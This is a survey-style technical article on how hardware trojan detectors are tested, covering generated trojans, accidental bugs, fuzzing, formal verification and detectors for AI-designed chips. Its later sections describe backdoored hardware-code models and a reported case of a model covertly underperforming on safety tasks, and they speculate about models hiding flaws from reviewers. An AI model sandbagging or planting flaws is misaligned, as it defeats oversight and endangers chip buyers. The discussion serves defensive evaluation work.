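Detection rates on trojans from different generators are not comparable, even for the same detector. HW2VEC found about 87 percent of the trojans from *Trojan Playground* and none of GHOST's, but the first set was in netlists, the second was in RTL code, and the training data differed. Results can conflict even on identical circuits. Sreekumar and colleagues note that the developers of SilentBite, another generator, reported a much higher detection rate on GHOST's designs, using a graph-based detector that they did not describe in detail.

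Other researchers may not be able to recreate a suite that a commercial language model wrote. Sreekumar and colleagues used GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5 to refuse to write trojans, but Thangellamudi and colleagues used GPT-5 successfully. Thangellamudi's team also found that two other models often produced faulty trojans from the same instructions, and that some models' safeguards blocked the work entirely. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the finished circuits, but then the suite is a fixed list again, and researchers can tune their detectors to it. It would be better to publish one batch for development and keep another secret for scoring, as Sarihi's group proposed for Seeker1.

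Cruz and colleagues hope that a large population of generated trojans will give a reliable estimate of how many trojans a detector can find, but the estimate would apply only to trojans from that generator. These programs also cannot generate some kinds of attack. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, point out that trojans modeled in RTL code or netlists do not represent attacks hidden inside a chip's standard cells.

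Generators are more useful for controlled comparisons. A researcher can put the same trojan into many hosts, or change only its location, as Gohil and colleagues did. Every infected circuit also has a clean original, so measuring false alarms should take little extra work, yet most of these studies do not report them. Generators can also work on circuits of realistic size. Popryho and colleagues insert trojan-like patterns into industrial-scale netlists without changing the design's user-visible behavior, which lets them test detectors without releasing a working attack.

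## Planted trojans and accidental bugs as test material

Researchers have no real trojans to test detectors on, but they have many real bugs. Chip companies publish lists of errors in their products, and open-source processor projects keep public records of bugs and fixes. A bug can do the same damage as a trojan, for example by letting an ordinary program read protected memory. If methods that find bugs also find trojans, researchers could test detectors on bugs and rely less on guesses about what attackers would do.

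Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Design for Assurance* that there is "no strict line" between a trojan and a design flaw that tests rarely reach. They say a big difference is that only the trojan is malicious. They expect their detector, which looks for logic that rarely or never changes, to work equally well on both. But intent influences where a flaw is and how it behaves, and therefore how easy it is to find.

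### What intent changes

An attacker chooses a rare trigger. The trigger of AES-T1000, for example, fires for one input in 2<sup>128</sup>. An accidental bug takes effect in whatever situation the engineer overlooked, which may be rare or may come up whenever a program uses a certain instruction. A bug is unlikely to affect exactly one 128-bit number, because the code would have to single out that number.

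Testing also affects accidental bugs and planted trojans differently. Engineers make mistakes without regard to the tests, and the tests then remove the bugs that are easy to trigger. The remaining bugs are harder to find, so it matters whether a researcher collects bugs early in a project or after the chip is on sale. An attacker tries to avoid the tests from the start, and the builders of the Trust-Hub netlists imitated this when they chose where to place their trojans.

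An attacker can study a published detector and design trojans to evade it. DeTrust, for example, presents trojans redesigned to evade FANCI and VeriTrust. Accidental bugs aren't designed to evade detectors, so a detection rate measured on them should stay accurate after publication, at least until design habits change.

Most planted trojans add logic to a circuit, while many accidental bugs are wrong connections or missing cases. UCI and FANCI search for logic that has little or no effect, so they may have nothing to flag when the bug is a missing check.

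Researchers know about an accidental bug only if somebody has found it, and they can't calculate what share of these bugs a method finds because nobody knows how many remain. With planted trojans, they know how many there are and where, but not whether real attackers would build anything similar. A compromise is to copy real bugs into other designs, which gives a known number of flaws with a realistic form.

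### Shallow and deep flaws

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Call a flaw shallow if a short, ordinary test can reveal it, and deep if it takes effect only after rare values or a long sequence of events. Suppose a tool finds 95 percent of shallow flaws and 10 percent of deep ones. If a share *s* of all flaws is shallow, the weighted sum introduced earlier becomes

*D* = 0.95*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*).

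| Flaws | Share that is shallow | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental bugs | 90% | 86.5% |
| Bugs left after earlier testing | 33% | 38.3% |
| Trojans | 5% | 14.3% |
| Trojans from an attacker who picks only deep flaws | 0% | 10% |

The calculation for the second row starts with 1,000 bugs, 900 shallow and 100 deep. If earlier tests remove 95 percent of the shallow bugs and 10 percent of the deep ones, 45 shallow and 90 deep bugs remain. A new tool with the same detection rates would find only 38.3 percent of the remaining bugs, even if its misses were unrelated to those of the earlier tests. Bugs that have escaped a company's tests are therefore better stand-ins for trojans than bugs from an early draft.

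A test on bugs could still reveal the tool's weakness if the researchers reported shallow and deep flaws separately, but they would need many deep bugs. In a sample of 100 ordinary bugs, about ten would be deep, and the tool would find perhaps one. At 90 percent confidence, finding one out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate between 0.5 and 39 percent.

### One method on bugs and trojans

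Ganesan, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Pre-Silicon Verification of Processor Cores*, ran one method on both planted trojans and accidental bugs in the same two processors, V-scale and RIDECORE. V-scale is simple and executes instructions in order, while RIDECORE is more complex and can execute them out of order.

The method uses bounded model checking, in which software treats the circuit as logical formulas and searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks a given rule within a limited number of clock cycles. The rule here needs no trusted reference. The method divides the processor's registers into two halves that start with the same values, has the processor carry out every instruction once in each half, and checks that the results match. For example, if registers 1 and 17 both hold 0 and the processor adds 2 to each, both should then hold 2. If a trojan cancels only the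 first addition, the registers hold 0 and 2, and the software reports the mismatch.

An earlier version of the method had found every recorded bug in several microcontroller cores used in cars. It started each search from a fixed state, such as the one just after power-on, so it could find only flaws that take effect soon afterwards. On a large chip with several processors, the software could search about 30 clock cycles ahead in 24 hours, which would be too few to find a trojan that waits for a particular sequence of 256 instructions.

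Ganesan and colleagues therefore let the software choose the starting state, which they call a symbolic starting state. If a trojan fires when a 128-bit counter is full, the software can start with the counter one step from full, and nobody has to know beforehand that the counter exists. However, the software may choose a state the processor could never reach and then report a flaw that isn't there. To prevent this, the method waits until all instructions already in progress have finished and requires the two halves of the registers to match at that point.

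| Processor | Planted flaws | Number | Found from a fixed state | Found from symbolic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-scale | Bugs with long triggers | 117 | 33% | 100% |
| V-scale | Trojans | 156 | 15.3% | 100% |
| RIDECORE | Bugs with long triggers | 120 | 5% | 100% |
| RIDECORE | Trojans | 195 | 8.7% | 100% |

The trojans came from the research literature. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019), an earlier draft, puts the number of source papers at more than 140. Some trojans were built with methods that evade UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust, but these methods did not hide them from this check because it examines the processor's results, not how often a wire changes. The check raised no false alarms, but two processors are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate on others.

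The results suggest that trigger length mattered more than whether a flaw was labelled a bug or a trojan. The fixed-state version found all the recorded bugs in the car microcontrollers but at most a third of the bugs with long triggers. The different processors may explain some of that drop. The gap between bugs and trojans was smaller and varied in direction, with bugs easier to find in V-scale and trojans easier to find in RIDECORE. The software found all the bugs and trojans once it no longer had to work through the whole trigger sequence.

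The experiment provides much less evidence about intent, because the researchers made both kinds of flaw by adding a small circuit that waits for a condition and then flips bits on a chosen wire. In effect, they compared two lists of triggers. The bugs were harder versions of ones from commercial chips, but a real mistake seldom includes a circuit that waits for 256 instructions.

Real bugs in the same processors were much shallower. Ganesan and colleagues discovered five previously unknown bugs, three in RIDECORE and two in V-scale. Starting from the power-on state, the software found each one in 2 to 93 seconds. When it could choose the starting state, the three in RIDECORE took 25 to 64 minutes.

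The counts in the table also overstate the variety of the flaws. The 195 trojans are combinations of 13 triggers, five effects and three construction methods, and the 120 bugs are combinations of 40 triggers and three effects. Two of the 13 trojan triggers are 128-bit and 256-bit counters, which would take far too long to fire, like the counter in AES-T900.

The perfect score covers only flaws that the comparison can reveal. If an instruction always gives the same wrong answer for certain inputs, both halves of the registers contain the same error and the check passes. Ganesan and colleagues leave such flaws to other methods, which they consider highly effective at finding them. But an attacker could make the processor multiply just one pair of 32-bit numbers incorrectly. There are 2<sup>64</sup> such pairs, so random tests would be very unlikely to include that pair. The method also can't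 detect trojans that leak data without changing a result.

The researchers exploited a similar gap in a related method, S²QED, which compares two copies of a processor. They wrote eight trojans whose triggers affect both copies alike, and S²QED found none of them. Nobody tried to evade the new method in the same way, so its 100 percent detection rate applies to attackers who don't know about it.

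Ganesan and colleagues also made very deep bugs without imitating an attacker. They ran a program on RIDECORE, stopped it at a random time, executed 100 random instructions and recorded the values of 128 randomly chosen flip-flops. They then planted a bug that takes effect only when all 128 have those values again. Of 1,800 such bugs, the method found none when it started from a fixed state. When it started from symbolic states, it found 1,763 and ran out of time on the other 37. Each trigger copies a state the processor has been in, so it can fire, unlike many triggers in the Trust-Hub netlists.

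### Mistakes copied from real chips

Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018), in *When a Patch is Not Enough*, used flaws that look more like real mistakes. The team, which included three Intel employees, studied published chip errors and security reports. They then planted similar flaws in PULPissimo, an open-source design that combines a processor with memory and other components. Typical examples are a missing case, a wrong condition and two components with overlapping memory addresses. The final list had 31 flaws, including some that were already in the design.

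Hack@DAC 2018, a public contest, used the design as its test material. 54 teams spent about three months looking for flaws by reading and simulating the code. Separately, the researchers tried commercial formal verification software, which checks whether a design can ever break a rule that an engineer has written.

| Found by | Planted flaws, of 21 | Flaws already in the design, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
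| Formal verification | 9 | 6 |
| Contest teams | 10 | 9 |
| At least one of the two | 16 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

Formal verification found 15 of the 31 flaws even though the researchers knew where each one was when they wrote the rules. They could not write a suitable rule for 14 flaws. An engineer with an unfamiliar design would probably do worse.

The contest teams missed about half of the planted flaws. They seem to have done much better on the flaws already in the design, finding nine out of ten, but that list includes only flaws that somebody noticed. Counting any that everyone overlooked would lower the rate, so only the planted flaws allow a fair estimate of how much the teams missed.

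Few of the flaws on this list are hard to find because of a rare trigger. One that escaped both searches leaves the AES encryption key in unprotected memory all the time. Whether that memory is protected depends on firmware settings, so checking it requires more than the RTL code. Dessouky and colleagues call bugs that are especially hard to detect HardFails. They give four causes: effects that spread across several modules, leaks through timing, data left in caches, and interaction with firmware. To show the danger, they wrote a software attack that exploits a flaw every team had missed.

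A flaw can therefore be deep even without a trigger. Testing a method on trojans with rare triggers shows little about how well it handles the four causes, any of which an attacker could also exploit.

### Bugs injected by software

A list of 31 flaws is short, and researchers can tune their tools to it. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) describe a program that automatically injects new bugs into a processor. They built it to compare fuzzers, which run large numbers of random programs on a simulated processor and look for wrong results.

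A fuzzer needs correct results to compare against. Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that most hardware fuzzers use a reference model, a fast software version of the processor that reproduces what programs can see but not its internal details. This model is trusted and doesn't depend on the vendor's code.

Bölcskei and colleagues examined 177 real bugs in open-source processors and found that each fit one of two patterns. In a signal mix-up, the designer uses the wrong signal. The project's summary of *Encarsia* gives the example of a bug in Ibex that allowed unauthorized access to debugging registers because the code used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one. In a broken conditional, the code handles some cases wrongly or not at all.

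The program imitates a mix-up by swapping the sources of two randomly chosen signals, and a broken conditional by deleting a case or making a condition too permissive. Formal verification then proves that each bug used in the tests can change something visible to software.

The program can inject about 1,000 bugs of each pattern into a processor, according to Bölcskei and colleagues' instructions for repeating their experiments. They tested three fuzzers on 60 bugs, 30 in the Rocket processor and 30 in the more complex BOOM. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) later tested their own fuzzer, HiFuzz, on 30 bugs per processor from the same collection, and gave every fuzzer 24 hours for each bug.

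| Fuzzer | Bugs found in the 2025 test, of 60 | Bugs found in the 2026 test, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DifuzzRTL | 25 | 25 |
| ProcessorFuzz | 25 | 25 |
| Cascade | 24 | 26 |
| HiFuzz | Not tested | 30 |

Extra fuzzing time seems to make little difference. Bölcskei and colleagues expect half-hour runs to reproduce nearly all their results, and DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz found no more bugs in the 24-hour test than in the original one. Most injected bugs apparently either show up quickly or don't show up within a day, like the shallow and deep flaws in the invented example.

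More thorough exploration of the processor didn't help much either. On Rocket, HiFuzz reached about eight times as many control-register states as DifuzzRTL but found 12 bugs to DifuzzRTL's 10. Bölcskei and colleagues found that DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz detected the same bugs whether or not measurements of how much they had explored guided their search. The fuzzers missed bugs because some never tried certain types of instruction and others did not create unusual situations such as a full buffer.

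HiFuzz's lead is too small to be conclusive. Suppose it found every bug that Cascade found and four more. If the two fuzzers were equally good, all four differences would favor the same fuzzer with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or one in eight. The older fuzzers also found three bugs in the collection that they had previously missed when Bölcskei and colleagues ran them in a different software setup.

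Injected bugs may be easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) describes a test of eight fuzzers for ordinary software that used more than 80 years of processor time. None found any of the 50 real bugs in the test programs, and the planted bugs were significantly easier to find. The comparison is harder to make for processors. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) reports that its fuzzer found 37 new bugs in five of six processors. But nobody knows how many bugs those processors contain, so the fuzzer's detection rate on real bugs can't be calculated and compared with its 40 percent rate on injected bugs.

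Language models may produce more varied bugs than random swaps do. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses several cooperating language-model agents to write realistic bugs in RTL code, mainly to supply the large, diverse training sets that learned debugging tools need.

None of these scores would carry over to a trojan with a very rare trigger. Even a fuzzer that is good at finding swapped signals has practically no chance of guessing a secret 128-bit number. Its score would be more informative about trojans that resemble mistakes.

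### Flaws that could be either

An attacker might well disguise a trojan as a mistake. Several flaws in PULPissimo would serve the purpose. One lets software write to the processor's control registers without being in secure mode, and another leaves the debugging unit open after somebody has entered the password once. If a customer found such a flaw in a purchased block, the vendor could apologize and send a corrected version, but it would be much harder to explain a comparison with a secret 128-bit number.

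Disguising a trojan as an accidental bug has drawbacks for the attacker. A flaw without a secret trigger is more likely to show up in ordinary tests, and anyone who discovers it can use it. Some plausible mistakes also achieve very little. In another PULPissimo flaw, which the contest teams missed, the debugging unit checks only 31 of the 32 bits of a password, but this only halves the number of guesses an intruder needs.

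Detectors that look for dormant logic would probably miss such trojans too. Leaving out a check adds no gates and no dormant trigger, and it may even make the circuit slightly smaller. Formal verification found the password flaw only after the researchers had written a rule about passwords.

Attackers can also hide trojans in the gaps in a specification. Hu and colleagues describe such trojans, which the attacker triggers with inputs that a legitimate user would never send. PULPissimo contained a similar but accidental flaw, an incomplete list of cases in its arithmetic unit that can cause unpredictable behavior.

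Some trojans have a trigger that requires two signals to be 1 at the same time, although the circuit's logic never allows this. The attacker forces it by running the chip too fast, so that some signals arrive late. Judged by its logic alone, such a trigger looks just like the impossible ones in the Trust-Hub netlists, or like logic that a careless designer forgot to remove. The Trust-Hub triggers were meant to respond to ordinary inputs, so they are still defective as benchmarks, but a reviewer can't dismiss every logically impossible trigger as harmless.

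Some researchers now work on bugs and trojans together. CITADEL, for instance, bases its trojans on a catalog of known design weaknesses. Its developers, Thangellamudi and colleagues, cite LAMBDA, a 2025 conference paper that uses language models for "malicious bug detection and analysis in hardware designs". The term "malicious bug" suits a deliberate flaw that looks accidental, though it doesn't settle how anyone would prove intent.

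An engineer repairing a chip doesn't need proof that the flaw was deliberate, because the repair is the same either way. Intent matters when a company decides whether to trust the vendor's other products. The company can seldom determine intent from the code alone, especially if an AI model wrote it.

### The case for each

The best argument for using accidental bugs as test material is that researchers don't have to imagine them. Engineers made these mistakes in working designs, and the repairs confirm that they were mistakes. Nobody chose their locations to suit a theory about attackers. The bugs also reveal weaknesses that people designing a trojan suite might overlook, such as flaws that depend on firmware.

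Bugs can serve as a minimum test for any method that is supposed to catch every departure from specified behavior. A method that misses most simple wiring mistakes is unlikely to do better against somebody who is hiding a flaw. This doesn't apply to FANCI or other detectors of dormant logic, which could overlook every missing check and still be good at finding triggers. Published bugs are also less risky than published trojans if the manufacturers have repaired them.

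Testing a detector against an opponent requires planted trojans, because only someone acting as an attacker can choose the rarest practical trigger, study the detector and try again after being caught. No collection of bugs can show how the detector performs against such an attacker. In the invented example, the detector scores 86.5 percent on bugs, but an informed attacker could reduce its score to 10 percent. A fixed trojan suite has much of the same weakness.

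A single experiment could use both kinds of flaw. Researchers could plant flaws in the same host circuits, varying the length of the trigger and making some flaws by adding logic and others by altering or removing it. They could then report a detection rate for each combination and let informed attackers try to lower it. An engineer looking for mistakes would give the most weight to combinations common in real bug records. A buyer worried about trojans would look at the lowest rate, since an attacker can choose that combination.

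## Testing detectors for designs made by AI

Researchers have tested trojan detectors almost entirely on host circuits designed by people. AI models now design parts of commercial chips, and their flaws may differ from both human engineers' mistakes and the trojans in published benchmark suites. The clean parts of AI designs may also look different, which could change how often detectors raise false alarms.

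### How much of chip design AI does

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, about its work on AMD processors and on Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the models redesigned adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, reducing the cell area of its vector unit by about 13 percent and of its matrix unit by about 10 percent. For AMD, the models rewrote the RTL code of an important block, already heavily optimized by engineers, in a flagship graphics processor. webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026) reports improvements of up to 14 percent in performance, power and area, and says some of the changes are in designs already sent for manufacturing.

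Other projects start from a written specification. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the full layout of a processor in 12 hours. The processor, VerCore, exists only in simulation and is about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip design for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and an AI system designed and verified the circuit in under two weeks. Redwood runs on a programmable chip.

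Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip design software, also plans to release a platform with seven specialized AI agents by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). But most agents still fail at hard design tasks. The best score on a deliberately difficult new benchmark was 16.6 percent, achieved by an agent running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

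When an AI model improves an existing block, engineers can use the old version as a reference if they trust it. Comparing the two is harder if the timing has changed, as with one Jalapeño multiplier that now takes one clock cycle instead of two. VerCore, a processor designed from 219 words, has no older version. Its developers compared it with a standard simulator of the RISC-V instruction set, but such a comparison covers only behavior visible to programs, so it could miss a key leaking through power consumption.

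### Ordinary model errors

A flaw in an AI-made design can come from an ordinary mistake by the model, from someone who tampered with the model or its training data, or from a model that does poor work without disclosing it. There is far more evidence about ordinary mistakes than about the other two causes.

Mistakes that stop a circuit from working are becoming rare on small tasks. In *BEHAVE*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for hardware design, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote working RTL code for 95.7 to 99.4 percent of the tasks in three older benchmarks. It succeeded on 85 percent of the tasks in a harder benchmark that the paper introduced.

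Security flaws are much more common. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, took 98 blocks from open-source chip projects and wrote a specification for each that described its function but left out its security requirements. Real specifications often have the same gap. Engineers on OpenTitan, one of the projects, recorded 283 security measures in separate configuration files, and none appeared only in the functional description.

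Five language models then wrote each block in four hardware languages, five times per language. Yang and colleagues ran functional tests on every result to check whether the block worked, and security tests to look for one of five catalogued weaknesses. A security test might check whether secret data remained in a buffer after an operation, or try to access a register without the necessary privilege. The researchers also tried two other instructions to the models and their own method, RTL-Obliger, which derives missing security requirements from the specification and has the model revise a working draft to meet them. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

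| What the model received | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both | Working designs that failed on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 75% |
| Instruction to analyze security first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% | 28% |
| Name and description of the relevant weakness | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16% |
| Requirements found by RTL-Obliger | 71.9% | 69.5% | 61.6% | 14% |

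When the models were given only the specification, three out of four of their working designs had a security flaw that the tests exposed. The models could write many of the missing protections when asked, but they then made more functional mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna was the best of the five on security and passed 35 percent of the security tests without help. MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional score but passed only 20 percent of the security tests, so a model that writes working circuits does not necessarily write secure ones.

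These rates may overstate the problem in practice, because the researchers deliberately left out the security requirements and turned off the models' extended reasoning. They also did not ask human engineers to work from the same specifications, and an engineer might have missed the unwritten requirements too. The rates could also understate the problem, because the tests covered one kind of weakness per block and a design that passed could have others. *HardSecBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with 924 tasks, also found that models with strong functional scores often leave out security protections.

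Accidental bugs resemble these errors more closely than trojans do. A block that encrypts correctly but leaves the key in a register has no trigger and is only missing the step that clears the key. Functional tests will not catch such flaws, so the flaws are more like bugs that survive a company's testing than bugs in an early draft. The models' own mistakes are the best test material, and researchers can produce them in large numbers. Yang's team generated 9,800 designs in the specification-only condition, and about 5,600 of them worked but failed a security test.

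### Tampering and undisclosed poor work

A person who tampers with a model can make it write flaws into its users' designs. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, notes that poisoned training data can give a hardware-code model a backdoor that responds to specific patterns, and that research on defenses lags behind research on attacks.

Planted trojans are the closer test material here because a person chooses the flaw and can study the detector first. An attacker who controls a model could still choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. A missing check, for example, would attract little suspicion because models often leave out security protections by accident. The test trojans should include flaws disguised as mistakes as well as ones with rare triggers. Tests of finished circuits also need to cover designs made from realistic requests,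 since a backdoor that responds to particular requests may leave every other design clean.

The third origin is the model. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this. The finding concerns research work, not chips.

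If a model did the same in chip design, the result might be an incomplete test program or a missing protection, which would look like an accidental bug. But the flaws might be distributed differently from accidental ones. They could cluster in the kinds of task the model handles badly, and a model with information about the review process could put them where reviewers seldom look. Trojans disguised as mistakes are probably the closest test material for this case. Bugs could again serve as a minimum test.

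### Why false-alarm rates may not carry over

FANCI, GNN4TJ and SALTY measured false alarms on circuits designed by people. Even in studies where a language model wrote the trojans, people had usually written the host circuits. Xiao and colleagues took TrojanLoC's hosts from public code and teaching materials, and Thangellamudi and colleagues used existing designs for CITADEL. None of these studies measured false alarms on clean circuits designed by AI.

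The rates could change in either direction. FANCI flags wires on which most inputs have little influence. An arithmetic unit must handle unusual values, such as infinity or the result of dividing zero by zero. FANCI will probably flag more wires if a model uses separate circuits for these values to save time, and may flag fewer if the model merges those circuits with the ordinary logic to save area. The Jalapeño results show that models do change the structure of arithmetic circuits, but not how a detector would respond.

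Larger changes are possible when AI designs the whole processor. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor whose architecture AI agents invented. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a conventional core that executes instructions in order. A detector trained on serial ports and AES circuits has no similar design in its training data, and learned detectors tend to do worse on unfamiliar host families.

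Detectors that read code could also learn to recognize who wrote it instead of whether it is malicious. In TrojanLoC's data, people wrote the clean designs and GPT-4.1 wrote the changes in every infected one, so a classifier trained on these examples could flag clean designs made by GPT-4.1. The effect may be small, because the trojans usually take up only part of a file and the researchers had removed revealing comments and names. To measure it, the researchers could have GPT-4.1 make harmless changes to the clean designs, about as large as the trojans, and count how many of the changed designs the detector flags.

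Yang's collection would allow a more general comparison. It includes a secure, human-written version of each of its 98 blocks, and AI models have written versions from the same specifications. Running a detector on clean human and AI versions of the same blocks would show whether its false-alarm rate depends on who designed them.

### What a test can certify

Suppose a detector finds all 30 flaws in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the flaws are independent, it will find all *n* flaws with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which a perfect score would still occur 5 percent of the time:

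(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 flaws, the approximation gives 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent.

| Flaws tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to GPT-4o's perfect score on the 14 original designs in *TrojanWhisper*. A single miss weakens a result considerably, since a detector that finds 29 of 30 flaws could have a true miss rate as high as 15 percent.

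Flaws that share a design provide less evidence than the same number of flaws with different designs. If the 30 flaws were ten copies each of three ideas, and the detector always caught or missed all copies of an idea together, the test would have only three independent results, and the miss rate could be as high as 63 percent. Language models can produce thousands of variations on a few ideas, so this problem is likely to grow.

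The limit also applies only to flaws like those in the test. If each of the 30 flaws was a missing access check, a perfect score does not measure how well the detector finds secret triggers.

A design may be unsafe to use even if it passes a detector with a low miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of flawed designs and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, and 75 percent of the designs it tests are flawed, the rate among working designs in Yang's specification-only condition. Of 1,000 designs, 75 of the 750 flawed ones and about 238 of the 250 clean ones would pass, so 24 percent of the designs that pass would be flawed. If only 1 percent of the designs were flawed at the start, about one in 940 of those that pass would be flawed. Improving the model that writes the circuits can therefore help a buyer as much as improving the detector.

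The same limit applies to false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of clean AI-made designs, researchers would need to test it on about 300 independent designs of this kind and get no false alarms.

### A test with separate scores

A test for AI-made designs needs at least three groups of circuits, all written by several models. The human-written versions in the last row let testers compare false alarms.

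| Group | Contents | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | Designs that work but fail a security test | Detection rate for each kind of weakness |
| Planted trojans | Rare triggers and disguised mistakes, added to AI-made hosts | Detection rate for each kind, including the lowest |
| Clean AI-made designs | Designs that passed security tests and independent review | False-alarm rate |
| Clean human-made designs | Blocks with the same functions | False-alarm rate for comparison |

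A detector that catches model errors but misses trojans could still get a good combined score. A company worried only about accidental errors might accept such a detector, but the detector would offer little protection against an attacker.

Clean AI-made designs are the hardest group to assemble, because a design can pass its tests and still have flaws. The security tests in Yang's study, for instance, check only the protections the researchers chose to exercise. If a detector flags a supposedly clean design, an engineer should check whether the flag is correct before counting it as a false alarm. Engineers should also review a random sample of the designs the detector did not flag. Otherwise they will find hidden flaws only where the detector was right, and they will overestimate its accuracy. Small blocks are a sensible place to start, because formal tools can check more of their behavior.

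Programs such as CITADEL could supply some of the trojans, since they need only a host's RTL code and information derived from it, but their settings would have to be stricter. CITADEL's instructions to the model call for a trigger that fires less than 0.01 percent of the time. A trigger just below that limit would fire about once in 10,000 opportunities, which is often enough for random tests to find it. People who know the detector should write some of the trojans too.

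Developers should fix the detector's threshold before the test and not see the test circuits in advance. Frostbite's results illustrate how much seeing the tests can matter. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* explains that people picked 25 programs to measure the processor and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other 15, Frostbite's advantage fell from 4.59 to 3.83 times, according to Downing. That was still large, but a score based only on the ten visible programs would have been misleading. All versions of a block should be in either the detector's training data or its test, not split between them.

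### When related models plant and search

Language models can write a design, plant flaws in it and review it. For example, in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) use a language model to look for catalogued weaknesses in RTL code. Using the same model or closely related models for more than one of these tasks is convenient, but the errors made in each task may coincide.

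Suppose a reviewing model misses 60 percent of the flaws made by a copy of itself but only 10 percent of flaws from other sources. If the copy designs 100 flawed circuits, 60 would pass the review, whereas someone who had tested the reviewer only on flaws from other sources would expect 10 to pass. These numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible if the reviewer and the designer share the same incomplete idea of security.

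Yang's results suggest that a copy of the model that made a design would miss only some of the design's flaws. When the models had to write a security analysis first, the average pass rate on the security tests rose from 23 to 54 percent, so they could identify many protections they had left out when given only the specification. A copy told to look for security problems may therefore catch many of the designer's omissions. But even when the researchers named the relevant weakness, about 41 percent of the designs failed the security tests, and a copy might misunderstand the same requirements as the designer.

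The overlap can also make a detector look too good. If a model can produce only certain kinds of trojan, and a related model looks for the same kinds, the test leaves out any that both would miss. GPT-4o did well on the trojans that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote for TrojanLoC. Their relationship may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that the trojans were easy to find. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 an explicit description of each trojan to make the malicious patterns clear, so an unrelated model might have done just as well.

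Researchers could separate these explanations by having several models plant flaws, then having each model look for the flaws planted by all of them, including its own. The table gives hypothetical detection rates for two models.

| Detector | Flaws planted by model A | Flaws planted by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 85% |
| Model B | 80% | 65% |

The two models find an average of 67.5 percent of their own flaws and 82.5 percent of each other's. This 15-point gap would suggest that the models have a blind spot for their own flaws. If one model were a better detector or planted harder flaws, both averages would change equally, leaving the gap the same. With 30 flaws for each combination of planting model and detecting model, the typical error in the gap would be about 8 points, so a convincing test would need more flaws.

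The comparison can't reveal a blind spot that all the models share. Most language models learn from much of the same public code and the same papers on trojans. Some of the flaws should therefore come from people, and some of the detectors should work without relying on a language model. The processor check by Ganesan and colleagues, for example, runs each instruction twice and compares the results.

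Similar problems affect the tests that decide which designs are correct. *HardSecBench* generates its reference designs and its tests in separate contexts, so neither is based on the other's text. This prevents direct copying, but if one model writes both, it can still make the same mistake in each because of its training. Some AI systems check RTL code against a Python model that reproduces its behavior at every clock cycle. *BEHAVE* points out that errors can spread here too, because the Python model can retain the RTL code's control logic. If that logic is wrong, both versions may agree and the check will pass.

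Business ties could make such overlaps more common. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies are building a joint model to operate chip-design tools. A company might use closely related models to write a circuit, run the tools that check it and search it for trojans. If somebody had tampered with the common model, or if it deliberately underperformed, all three steps could fail together. A buyer should ask which models designed and checked a circuit, and have at least one check that depends on none of them.
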